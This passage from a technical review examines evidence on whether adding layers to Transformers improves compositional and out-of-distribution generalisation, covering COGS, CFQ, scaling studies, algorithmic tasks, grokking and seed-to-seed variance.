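The overall accuracy curves in the paper average five runs, but the full table of scores, the lexical and structural breakdown, and both controls rest on one run per condition. This matters because Kim and Linzen found that accuracy on COGS varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, though their networks were much smaller and not pretrained. If the pretrained networks vary even half as much, the differences between neighbouring depths beyond four layers could easily be due to the seed. The jump from one layer to two and the failure on structural cases at every depth are too large and consistent for the seed to explain.

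Giving networks the same number of weights also doesn't equalise their running time. By Petty and colleagues' formula, processing one token takes 2N + 2·n_layers·n_ctx·d_attn operations, where N is the total number of weights and n_ctx is the length of the context, here 1,024 tokens. In the 374M class, going from 2 layers to 32 adds only about 8% more operations. But the time per training step grew almost linearly with depth, so the deeper networks took many more hours to train. Since the later layers also improve accuracy only slightly, Petty and colleagues recommend building Transformers shallower than is usual for their size.

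Evidence from deeper networks that kept their width makes it less likely that the narrowing hid an effect of depth on structural cases. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained ordinary Transformers of 8, 16 and 24 layers on questions that require chaining several facts. The deeper networks often did better in distribution and could follow longer chains than a 4-layer network, but still did not generalise out of distribution to more complex questions. The result also depends on what gets narrower. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the number of attention heads had no significant effect on out-of-distribution accuracy, while the number of layers did.

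The lexical cases are supposed to test words in unfamiliar places, but a network pretrained on 131 billion tokens of web text has already been trained on many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that pretrained models did drastically worse when the researchers replaced the test words with ones that had not occurred in pretraining, while models without pretraining were unaffected. Earlier exposure may therefore explain some of the lexical accuracy in Petty and colleagues' results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on program code, also improved results on COGS.

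Differences in the amount of training text cannot easily explain the effect of depth, because networks of every depth trained on the same amount, except in the equal-perplexity control, where the deeper ones trained on less. But the deeper networks may have retained more from training about particular words, in which case the gain would reflect knowledge of English more than an ability to recombine parts. Repeating the depth comparison with invented words would help distinguish these explanations.

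### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies at equal size mostly agree that very shallow networks do worse and that adding layers eventually stops helping, but they measure ordinary performance, not compositional generalisation. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a 36-layer language model with a wider 9-layer one. Both had 1.01 billion weights outside the token embeddings and used the same amount of arithmetic. The deeper model scored consistently higher on an average of six general benchmarks. The report acknowledges that comparing only two depths cannot show where the gains stop.

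*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) argues that the benefits of adding layers stop early. At about one billion weights, an 80-layer model had a loss of 2.98, against 2.82 for a 24-layer model (lower is better). At about seven billion, the losses were 2.42 with 64 layers and 2.30 with 32. Fahim and Karim attribute this to the training signal fading on its way back through a deep, narrow network, so that the earliest layers hardly learn. The larger gaps are probably real, but the evidence for a precise critical depth is thin. Every configuration used the same single seed, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. At a fixed width of 512, where adding layers also adds weights, the losses for 16, 24 and 32 layers were 3.435, 3.468 and 3.441, with no clear trend. The preprint also gives two different sizes for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion weights.

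Even a solid result about loss would not show whether depth helps out-of-distribution generalisation. In Petty and colleagues' 134M class, the 32-layer network had worse perplexity than the 12-layer one but a slightly better COGS score.

The best depth also seems to depend on scale and architecture. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, the depth with the lowest perplexity rose from 5 layers in the smallest size class to 12 and then 24 in the larger ones. *Depth Memory* (2026) tested a modified architecture at fixed sizes and found that moderate depth worked best at 400 million weights, while at 1.6 billion weights, perplexity kept falling as the networks got deeper. A competing architecture stopped benefiting from depth at the larger size. *Falcon Perception* (2026) found that the deepest and shallowest versions of a vision model with about 300 million weights scored 2 to 4 points below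 the best one.

The closest parameter-matched experiment on algorithmic tasks showed no advantage from depth. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) divided 100,000 weights among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 layers, reducing the width from 125 to 40 as layers were added. Training loss and test accuracy were similar for all five networks, and the shallow, wide ones ran much faster. This is consistent with the theorems about depth, because on graphs of limited size one wide layer may be able to compute what several narrow layers compute.

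*Less is More* (2025) compares networks at roughly equal computation, instead of equal weights, and finds that adding distinct layers makes generalisation worse. Its small network solves Sudoku puzzles by applying its layers repeatedly. Going from 4 layers to 2, and repeating them proportionally more often, halved the weights and raised accuracy on hard held-out puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%. The paper attributes the 4-layer network's lower accuracy to overfitting on too little data.

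The experiment most directly relevant to algorithmic rules still seems to be only a proposal. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) starts from proofs that a one-layer Transformer cannot perform three kinds of composition. To test whether more layers would remove this limit, it proposes increasing depth while keeping the number of weights fixed. Accuracy should improve if the problem is having only one layer, but should not improve on any of the three tasks if the limit lies in attention itself.

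## Experiments that scale model size and data on new combinations

Petty and colleagues kept model size constant to isolate the effect of depth, but developers usually make a model larger in every respect and train it on more data. If this were enough for networks to combine familiar parts correctly, extra layers might matter only because they add size.

### More data for a network of fixed size

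CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) is a benchmark from 2020 in which a network translates questions such as "Which art director of M0 was a parent of M1?" into database queries. A program builds each question from a known set of rules, so the data can be split to make each rule about as common in the test set as in the training set while the frequencies of rule combinations differ. Compound divergence measures this difference in combinations and is 0 for a random split. With about 100,000 training examples, a Transformer's accuracy fell from over 98% at divergence 0 to under 20% at 0.7.

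Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *\*-CFQ*, tested whether more data would close this gap. They trained a Transformer of fixed size for a fixed number of steps on between 10,000 and nearly 900,000 examples. On random splits, the error rate stopped falling between 100,000 and 300,000 examples. At higher divergences it was still falling at the largest training sizes, so extra data helped for longer when the test required new combinations. But even at a divergence of only 0.2, the error rate with the most data was about ten times that of the random split.

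Extending the grammar from 412 rules to 799 roughly tripled the level at which the error rate on random splits plateaued. Adding about 15 rules for building sentences raised the error almost as much as the whole extension did. Adding nearly 190 rules that mostly add vocabulary raised it less, although they allow many more possible questions. Petty and colleagues' networks likewise handled new words in familiar structures better than new structures.

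Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the error rate levelled off because they kept the network's size and the number of training steps constant. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a larger network would have made better use of the data, or whether adding layers would have helped.

### Larger pretrained models

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested two families of pretrained Google Transformers at different sizes. They used five versions of T5, with 60 million to 11 billion weights, and three of PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion. They adapted these models to each task in up to three ways. Fine-tuning updates all the weights. Prompt tuning freezes them and trains only 100 extra vectors placed before the input. In-context learning puts solved examples from the training set into the input, without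 any further training.

The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent on three out-of-distribution tests. The CFQ column averages the three hardest splits, and the GeoQuery column uses a split whose test examples are longer than its training examples.

| Model | Method | COGS-vf | CFQ | GeoQuery, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (60M) | fine-tuning | 88.7 | 27.8 | 40.3 |
| T5-base | fine-tuning | 90.5 | 31.8 | 40.0 |
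| T5-large | fine-tuning | 90.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 |
| T5-3B | fine-tuning | 89.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| T5-11B | fine-tuning | 89.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| PaLM-8B | fine-tuning | 90.6 | 34.0 | 43.6 |
| PaLM-62B | fine-tuning | 93.6 | 53.4 | 44.2 |
| T5-small (60M) | prompt tuning | 66.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| T5-11B | prompt tuning | 89.5 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| PaLM-8B | in-context | 32.1 | 1.0 | 28.8 |
| PaLM-62B | in-context | 44.8 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
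| PaLM-540B | in-context | 58.8 | 8.4 | 57.9 |

Making T5 about 180 times larger added one point to its fine-tuned score on COGS-vf and nothing on the longer GeoQuery examples. Qiu and colleagues describe the fine-tuning curves as generally flat or negative, with CFQ as the exception. Prompt tuning improved more with size and sometimes overtook fine-tuning. In-context learning improved steadily but usually scored below much smaller fine-tuned models. The largest PaLM scored 30 points below a fine-tuned T5 one nine-thousandth its size on COGS-vf, but it beat every fine-tuned model on the longer GeoQuery examples.

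Unlike Petty and colleagues' networks, the fine-tuned models all scored above 85.7% on COGS-vf, the highest score a network can get without solving any structural cases. T5-small must have solved at least 21% of the structural cases, T5-11B at least 29% and PaLM-62B at least 55%. Deep nesting remained the hardest part for these models.

Some of the errors suggest that larger fine-tuned models relied more on patterns specific to the training data. In a calendar task, most training requests involved either scheduling or the company's staff directory, and only a few combined the two. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", T5-small correctly looked up the team and invited its members, while T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting". With eight combined examples in training, T5-small got 15.8% of combined requests right and T5-11B got 11.4%. On one GeoQuery split, T5-11B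 answered a question about rivers flowing through a place with a query for rivers located in it. The incorrect three-token sequence in its query occurred 51 times in the training data, and the correct one occurred four times. In 72% of the model's errors on that split, the sequence it wrote was more common in training than the correct one.

Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not test depth separately. The T5 versions partly separate depth from width, because the three largest all have 24 layers in the encoder, which reads the input, and 24 in the decoder, which writes the output. These three differ only in width, so their flat scores are evidence about width. The two smaller versions have fewer layers and are also narrower. T5's gain on CFQ, from 27.8% to 38.7%, came almost entirely between T5-small and T5-large. This fits the idea that layers help, but the added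 width could also explain the gain, and each score comes from a single run. The larger PaLM models are both deeper and wider than the smaller ones, so they don't separate the two effects.

The weak in-context results were partly due to how the researchers prompted the models. Drozdov and colleagues (2022) reported a new best result on CFQ in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. They had the model break a question into parts and build the query in stages, which also spreads the work over more passes through the layers. T5 and PaLM are several generations old, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

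### Small networks that learned to recombine parts

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary networks can learn to combine parts in new ways if they have enough data and are large enough. (The paper's first version had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.)

Redhardt and colleagues' main task uses a set of M matrices, called modules. Each problem type is defined by a sum of up to K modules, each multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 1. This sum gives the weights of a small network with one hidden layer. The learner receives an input and a description of the selected modules, and must predict the small network's output. The researchers trained learners on some selections of modules and tested them on others.

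Most of the learners were feed-forward networks without attention. With 16 modules used up to three at a time, they reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out selections, where 1 means perfect predictions. This was true for six ways of describing the selection, including an instruction in words and a set of worked examples. The number of selections needed in training grew much more slowly than the number of possible selections. On a second task, the network chose moves on a grid according to a combination of preferences, with 82% to 92% accuracy on new combinations.

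The paper also proves that a feed-forward network can approximate the main task to within an error of ε using a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M. The proof builds such a network. Its first layer adds up the selected modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The next layers multiply the result by the input, using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A feed-forward network can approximate x² with straight segments. With n segments between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so the number of segments needed for an error of ε grows as 1/√ε.

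Memorising a separate answer for every selection takes much more capacity. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. Doubling the number of modules therefore multiplies the cases to memorise by about 113, but at most doubles the neurons that the general solution needs. If training favours solutions that need less capacity, it should become more likely to find the general one as the number of modules grows. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that training finds it.

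More modules require a wider network but not a deeper one, because the construction has the same number of layers for any number of modules M. Redhardt and colleagues compared networks with two and four hidden layers at a range of widths. Given enough data, larger networks generalised better, but they did not separate the effect of two extra layers from that of extra weights. For Transformers, they varied only the data. Transformers needed fewer training selections than the plain networks did, which is evidence about architecture, not depth.

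### Vision models that failed on unseen pairs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other property. The test used the remaining pairs. The network was always a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, so the experiment varied the data and neither depth nor width. (The researchers report that a Transformer did no better.)

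With three values per property and two partners for each value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar pairs but fell by 27–95% on unseen ones. At least one property in each dataset had much smaller drops, of 3–17%. These results are optimistic because the researchers used test accuracy to choose which saved version of each network to report.

For coloured digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78%, which is worse than guessing among three options. A shortcut could explain this. Each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training, so a network can use the colour to rule out the third digit, which is always the right answer in the test.

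Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of training images of the same pairs, up to 120,000 images for some datasets, and accuracy on unseen pairs still fell by 60–80%. But in this experiment each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a network can label both properties correctly in training by using only colour, and more images of red squares won't expose the mistake. The experiment is good evidence that more images can't replace more varied pairs, but it doesn't show that more images are useless when the pairs are varied enough.

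Training on more varied pairs improved accuracy on the pairs left out of training. That accuracy was at chance when training covered less than about 10% of the possible pairs, 60–80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets once coverage passed 75%.

### What the training combinations have to settle

The two 2025 papers have more similar findings than their titles suggest, as Redhardt and colleagues also found that scaling failed when the training selections were badly chosen. Generalisation suffered if one module never appeared in training or if the modules formed two groups that never mixed. In the second case, two different sets of modules can give identical answers on all the training data but different answers when a problem mixes the groups. A larger network can fit the training data perfectly, but the data don't determine which set is right. Generalisation also dropped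 noticeably when some modules appeared only rarely, while having a few unusually common modules did no harm.

The same condition applies to a theorem in the vision paper. Suppose a network represents a picture as the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. Then the vector for a blue circle equals the vector for a blue square plus that for a red circle minus that for a red square, so three familiar pairs determine a fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that with such representations, seeing each value with two partners is enough to classify every unseen pair. This seems to require that the training pairs link up. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with stars and crosses, no such sum gives the vector for a red star. In their experiments, the additive structure emerged clearly only at high coverage. At moderate coverage, both properties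 could already be read from the network's internal vectors, but the network still misclassified many new pairs.

However, the classifiers failed in the experiment with three values and two partners each, even though every value appeared in training and all the pairs were linked. One likely reason is that there were only six pairs to learn, so they were easy to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues' argument about economical solutions applies when there are many combinations. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) provides some support from a different kind of system. A robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible combinations. Its success on the rest fell from 85.1% to 29% as the number of possible commands shrank from 180 to 48.

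Scale can help when the training combinations determine what each part does and how the parts fit together, and when there are enough of them to make memorising difficult. This may also explain why more data kept helping in Tsarkov and colleagues' experiments. Their new examples presumably included new combinations of rules, while Uselis and colleagues' extra images repeated the same pairs.

In both 2025 papers, the parts combine in parallel. The modules are all added in one sum, and a picture's colour can be determined without first working out its shape, so a new combination needs no more sequential steps than a familiar one. However, longer nested sentences and lists of permutations can need extra steps, and training on every pair of parts does not teach a network to carry those out.

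## Experiments that add layers to networks trained on one algorithmic task

The most direct way to test whether extra steps need extra layers is to train small Transformers from scratch on a task whose steps can be counted, and vary the number of layers. Most of the networks in this section have ten layers or fewer and answer in a single pass. The deeper ones usually also have more weights.

### One more step, two or three more layers

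A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each according to the same local rule. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) used rows of 20 cells, each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of the two nearest cells on each side. These five cells can form 32 patterns, and a rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

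The network receives ten successive rows produced by one rule and has to predict later rows. The rule isn't in the input, so the network must infer it. Burtsev drew a random rule and a random first row for each of 950,000 training examples, then tested on 100,000 examples whose rules never occurred in training, so memorising the training rules doesn't help. But the test rules come from the same family as the training rules, the rows are no longer than those in training, and the predictions reach no further ahead. By the usual definition, this is a demanding in-distribution test.

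A four-layer network got 96% of the cells right one row ahead, 80% two rows ahead, and less than 75% three or four rows ahead. These scores count single cells, which is more lenient than requiring a whole row to be right. To test whether the difficulty was in inferring the rule, Burtsev also trained a network with the rule in its input. It was nearly perfect one and two rows ahead but still got only about 75% of cells right beyond that, so applying the rule repeatedly was difficult even when the network was given the rule.

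Burtsev then varied the number of layers in networks that predicted the next four rows together. Predicting the first row accurately took two layers, the second four, the third seven and the fourth ten. This is the pattern to expect from a capacity limit, with shallow networks succeeding on the near rows and failing on the far ones.

The number of layers needed here grows with every row, whereas lists of permutations need only one extra round each time their length doubles. This is probably because two permutations of five objects combine into another permutation of five objects, while two automaton steps combine into a bigger rule. A cell's value two rows later depends on nine cells, so the rule needs a table of 512 entries. Four rows later it depends on 17 cells, and the table has 131,072 entries. A network could save layers by combining steps, but it would soon have to be very wide.

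The exact layer counts also depend on what the network has to output. When Burtsev trained four-layer networks to output the rule together with a single later row, they predicted about 85% of cells correctly three and four rows ahead, compared with about 75% for the network that output all four rows. The two tasks aren't equally hard, but the gap suggests that part of the failure at four layers came from training. All the networks also did better when they generated the rows one at a time, with a new pass through all their layers for each row.

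Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, found similar thresholds for recognising patterns. In one task, the network has to name the template that a sequence follows. The template ABA, for example, covers every sequence whose first and third symbols match and whose second is different. They proved that one layer can memorise a list of labelled sequences but cannot identify templates, while two layers can do both. Their networks have attention but no feed-forward stage, and the answer is read from the last position. In a single layer, that position can only add up separate contributions from each symbol, and no such sum shows whether two of the symbols match. With two layers, the first can compare the symbols and the second can use the result. A harder version, in which the network must also find the template's label among examples in the input, may need three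 layers.

### New symbols and longer counts

A network with enough layers for the steps of a task can still fail on a new kind of input. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) used a retrieval task called k-hop induction heads. Each hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the letter right after that occurrence. In the sequence "d b a d c a", the first hop from the final "a" leads to the second "d", and the next hop leads to "b". Their sequences had 30 letters and needed at most three hops.

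With 50,000 training sequences, ordinary Transformers reached almost zero in-distribution loss with only three layers. A variant with positional attention, in which the attention weights depend only on the positions and not on their contents, did worse and needed more layers, as one would expect in a task where the letters determine which position to attend to next.

The out-of-distribution test measured the loss at different numbers of layers on sequences made entirely of letters that did not appear in training. Both kinds of network did poorly. The number of hops was the same as before, so a lack of layers probably doesn't explain the ordinary networks' poor results. The new letters are a more likely cause. If each letter has its own learned vector, as is usual, the vectors for the new letters are untrained, and training has only discouraged the network from giving those letters as answers.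 Adding layers would not change either of these things.

Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks with ordinary attention and networks with positional attention on numerical tasks such as sorting and running totals. They used numbers between −2 and 2 for training and wider ranges for testing. With the same number of layers, the networks with positional attention did much better on the wider ranges, although in theory they often need more layers. For example, ordinary attention can approximate the minimum of n numbers in one layer by giving nearly all its weight to the smallest. Positional attention has to compare the numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes about log₂ n layers. The accuracy of the one-layer method depends on the size of the numbers, which may be why it transfers badly to a new range.

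A transformer's ability to count is limited mainly by its width. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. If the vectors have at least as many components as the vocabulary has symbols, each symbol can have its own component and a single layer can keep a separate count for each. With a larger vocabulary, symbols have to share components and their counts interfere.

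The researchers fixed the vector length at 64 and the sequence length at 100, then increased the number of layers and attention heads together. The bigger networks made smaller errors and handled larger vocabularies, but as the vocabulary grew, every network eventually did no better than always predicting the average count. Since layers and heads increased together, the experiment doesn't show how much the layers contributed.

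Their theory gives depth a definite role. Consider N copies of one symbol followed by a final symbol, where the task is to count the final symbol. The answer changes by N depending on whether the final symbol matches the others, so the network must turn the difference between two symbols' vectors into a difference of N in its output. If there are m symbols, with vectors of length d and norm at most R, some two of them lie within 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) of each other. If each layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, then L layers can magnify it by K^L, and for some such sequence the error is at least

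N/2 − K^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Adding layers raises K^L and weakens the limit, but the limit is already very weak at the sizes in the experiment. With d = 64 and m = 512, the factor 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) is about 10, so for N = 100 the bound drops to zero once K^L · R exceeds about 5. The interference between tallies better explains why these networks failed.

In a separate test, Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 50 symbols and tested them on up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. They did not vary depth, but their analysis suggests that more layers would not have been enough. One way to count is to attend equally to every copy of a symbol, so that each copy gets a weight of one divided by the count. A feed-forward stage then has to convert this weight back into the count, and its width must grow in proportion to the longest sequence.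 Short training sequences contain no large counts, so the network is never trained to convert the weights for them.

### Layers that training does not put to use

Graph search shows most clearly what happens when a network has more layers than its training examples need. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained networks to name the next point on a path to a goal, given a directed graph without cycles, a start and the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

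Randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them was already inaccurate at five. So the researchers designed graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples was nearly perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the largest that fitted in its input.

To find out how, they changed individual attention weights and traced which changes affected the answer. In most of the examples they analysed, the network used each point's vector to store the set of points reachable from it. In every layer, attention brings in the set belonging to one of those reachable points, and the network merges the two sets. On a path numbered from 1 to 9, the set for point 1 can extend to point 2 after one layer, point 3 after two, point 5 after three and point 9 after four. The distance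 can double with each further layer, so six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20.

The researchers then trained a network of the same size on lookaheads of 12 or less. It also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond. Capacity cannot explain the failure, because the first network also had six layers and managed 20. Kim, He and colleagues attribute it to inefficient merging of the networks' records, since many merges did not combine the largest sets available in that layer. A network with layers to spare can still reach 12 steps this way, with no increase in training loss. The same difficulty arose in the permutation example, where a network had room for a fourth round that it never needed for its training lists.

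Ye and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. Their simplified one-layer network can reach three hops, but it failed on three-hop chains when no training graph had a path longer than two hops. When the training graphs included three-hop paths, it handled both lengths. Graphs beyond a network's capacity encourage guessing, but small numbers of them did no harm, and networks trained with a few could still be perfect on the chains.

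Following implications in logic is the same problem as searching a graph whose points are statements. Kim, He and colleagues repeated their training on sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and saw similar learning behaviour. Nested expressions also need more steps as they get deeper, and extra layers have not been enough for them either, as with the structural cases of COGS.

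Larger graphs caused a different failure. In experiments with 14 seeds for each graph size, the share of eight-layer runs that learned the training task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, although eight layers can in principle follow much longer paths than these graphs contain. The failed runs did not reach 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution, so they had got stuck rather than settled on a shortcut that fitted the data perfectly.

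To see whether larger networks would help, the researchers kept the graphs at up to 31 points and increased the length of the networks' vectors. The larger networks reached a plateau in the loss sooner but were no quicker to get past it, because they already had room for the solution and the problem was finding it. This experiment tested width, and extra layers might affect training differently. Kim, He and colleagues conclude that future Transformers will not learn to search with standard training, which is a strong conclusion to draw from networks this small, though they allow that much larger models might succeed.

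*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studied model size in a different version of the problem, where each connection is a separate training example and the network therefore has to store the graph in its weights instead of reading it from the input. As the title indicates, success depended on the kind of graph.

### A deeper network finds a better method, then loses it

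In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), extra layers both helped and hurt. The tasks have the form z = ax + by modulo 29, meaning that z is the remainder after division by 29. Each pair (a, b) is a separate task, making 841 in all. The network sees a series of examples, each giving x, y and z for the same hidden a and b, and has to predict z for a new x and y. The out-of-distribution test uses pairs (a, b) that did not occur in training.

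The networks had two, four or six layers, with four attention heads per layer and vectors of length 512. Each trained for 200,000 steps on between 8 and 512 tasks. Networks needed at least two layers to generalise to new tasks. At every depth, the number of training tasks determined whether the networks generalised, and the six-layer networks needed at least 256.

The two-layer and four-layer networks solved new tasks in different ways. Suppose the hidden task is a = b = 6, and the first example is x = 4, y = 21, z = 5. If the new input is x = 8, y = 13, it is twice the first example (since 42 divided by 29 leaves a remainder of 13), so the answer is twice 5, or 10. He and colleagues call this ratio matching, and it works only if the new input is a multiple of one of the examples. By a simple count, a network that did this perfectly could solve only about 65% of inputs this way after 31 random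 examples.

The better method combines examples. If the second example is x = 2, y = 6, z = 19, adding it to the first shows that x = 6, y = 27 must give z = 24. Ratio matching would fail here because the new input is not a multiple of either example. Any two examples that aren't multiples of each other determine the answer for every input.

With few examples, both networks relied on ratio matching. With about ten or more, the four-layer network switched to combining examples and became nearly perfect on new tasks, while the two-layer network kept using ratio matching. He and colleagues attribute this difference to the two-layer network's limited capacity. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, and the four-layer network also had about twice as many weights in its layers.

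With 256 training tasks, going from four layers to six made generalisation less stable. The six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks rose during training, then fell until the ability had largely faded. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since the same network had generalised earlier in the run. He and colleagues suggest that one part of the network memorises the training tasks while another works out the hidden a and b from the examples, and that the memorising part eventually dominates. The four-layer network kept a better balance between the two parts and still generalised at the end, while the two-layer network did not generalise at the end. With 512 tasks, the six-layer network's ability lasted. The paper's abstract calls generalisation transient in deeper models, but in the reported results the fading depends on the number of tasks as well as on depth.

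This also helps explain why we would not expect anything similar in the automaton experiment. A six-layer network can store 256 tasks, but storing rules would not help a network of this size when there are 4.3 billion of them and the test rules are always new. Extra layers are safer when memorising the training data brings little benefit.

### How the stopping time can reverse the result

Because of this fading, the same runs can support opposite conclusions about depth, depending on when the networks are compared. With 256 training tasks, the four-layer network does better than the six-layer one at the end of training, after 200,000 steps. But He and colleagues also report results with early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of each network, and there the networks with fewer layers did worse on new tasks.

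Early stopping shows whether training ever reaches weights that generalise, while the final network shows whether training keeps them. The best version is more informative about capacity, but it can overstate how well a network will perform in use, because choosing when to stop may require examples from the distribution that is supposed to be held out. Accuracy on the training tasks is a poor guide to when to stop, because in these experiments it tended to fall as accuracy on new tasks rose. A researcher who kept the version with the best training accuracy might well choose the one that memorised.

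A fixed computation budget also determines when training stops. If the six-layer network were limited to the computation used in the two-layer network's full run, it would stop after about 67,000 steps, possibly before its ability on new tasks had declined. Kim, He and colleagues trained networks to carry out a search one written step at a time, and found that larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed much more computation in total. The larger networks would therefore look better than the smaller ones if both had the same number of examples, but worse if both had the same amount of computation.

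## Experiments repeated over hundreds of random seeds

Random variation between seeds can also determine which of two depths looks better. Many of the studies so far used one to five seeds at each network size, too few to show how widely the results vary. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small Transformers from scratch at each size on two algorithmic tasks and examined the full distribution of scores.

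### Addition and counting at up to twelve layers

The format of the addition task makes the rule easier for a Transformer to carry out. The network writes the units digit first, so it can work out each carry before it needs it. Each digit also has a marker for its place. In the usual digit order, 42 + 39 = 81 would become a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To write the next digit, the network has to find the two digits with the right marker and add them and any carry from the previous column. This takes the same amount of work for every digit, and the network makes a new pass through all its layers each time, so longer sums don't need more layers, unlike longer lists of permutations.

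Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 200 random seeds at each of eight depths between 1 and 12 layers, running each model for 30,000 steps. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40.

In the counting task, which Zhou and colleagues had used in their RASP-L experiments, the network writes out every number from one given number to another. Training counts had up to 30 numbers and test counts had 60. The experiment covered five depths between 1 and 8 layers, with 250 seeds at each depth and 10,000 steps per run.

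Every network in these depth comparisons had vectors of length 512 and eight attention heads per layer, so deeper networks had more weights and used more computation.

### Two groups of runs

None of the smallest addition networks generalised to 40 digits. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums exactly right. The share of successful runs grew gradually with depth, except for a jump between two and three layers. The average score of the successful runs also rose gradually.

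An invented example shows how this affects the mean. Suppose successful runs always score 90% and failed runs always score 5%. If 30% of the shallow networks succeed, their mean score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5%. If 60% of the deeper networks succeed, their mean is 56%. The mean nearly doubles only because more runs succeed, and no single network scores close to either mean. The median changes even more abruptly, jumping from 5% to 90% once more than half the runs succeed.

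Zhao and colleagues saw this abrupt change on addition, where the most common score jumped at a certain depth while the share of successful runs changed only gradually. They could also pick out seeds whose scores rose steadily with network size and others whose scores jumped. A researcher with one run per size might report either pattern.

Some addition runs still failed at the largest sizes tested. Other networks of the same size succeeded with the same kind of data, so lack of capacity cannot explain those failures. Zhao and colleagues trained all the networks until they converged on the training distribution, so the failed runs had probably learned a method that works only up to the training length.

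The depth at which success first becomes possible is less clear. According to the main text, highly successful addition runs appear at three layers, but an appendix lists the two-layer networks among those with the clearest split.

Success on this test is also weak evidence that a network has learned the rule for addition. Numbers of 40 digits are only a seventh longer than the longest in training, and a run can pass the 20% threshold while getting most of its sums wrong. The counting test is more demanding because it doubles the length and requires at least 50% accuracy.

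### Checking that the scoring did not create the groups

Exact match can make two sets of networks look like clear successes and clear failures when they differ only modestly in accuracy on single digits. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 67% of whole answers right. At 90% per digit, it gets only 1.5% right.

To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure. For each test example, they took the network's highest loss on any token, given the correct tokens before it, and then averaged these losses over the examples. This measure changes gradually with the network's predictions, so it has no threshold that could split the runs artificially. The addition runs still formed two groups. In counting, the failed runs' scores were more spread out but still formed a visible group. The results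 were similar when they used the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token.

These measures still penalise a single bad token heavily. Zhao and colleagues chose them because errors are rare, and averaging over all tokens would hide most failures. The check rules out the pass mark as the cause of the split, but it does not show that the groups differ much on a typical digit.

### Perfect training scores and a missing layer

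The one-layer counting networks were nearly perfect on counts of 30 numbers, but every one failed on counts of 60. Making the single layer wider did not help. With two layers at width 512, only about 25% of the runs failed, and at the greatest depths none failed.

The failure on long counts looks like a capacity limit, even though the networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training distribution. One layer can apparently compute something that gives the right answers on short counts, but not a rule that also works on long ones.

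A plausible reason for the limit is that counting requires two dependent steps. The network must find the number in the text that marks the end of the current count, then compare the latest number with it. Chen and Zou's networks needed a second layer for a similar reason. A one-layer network might instead rely on how far back the end number is, which would fail at distances longer than any in training. Both explanations are conjectures.

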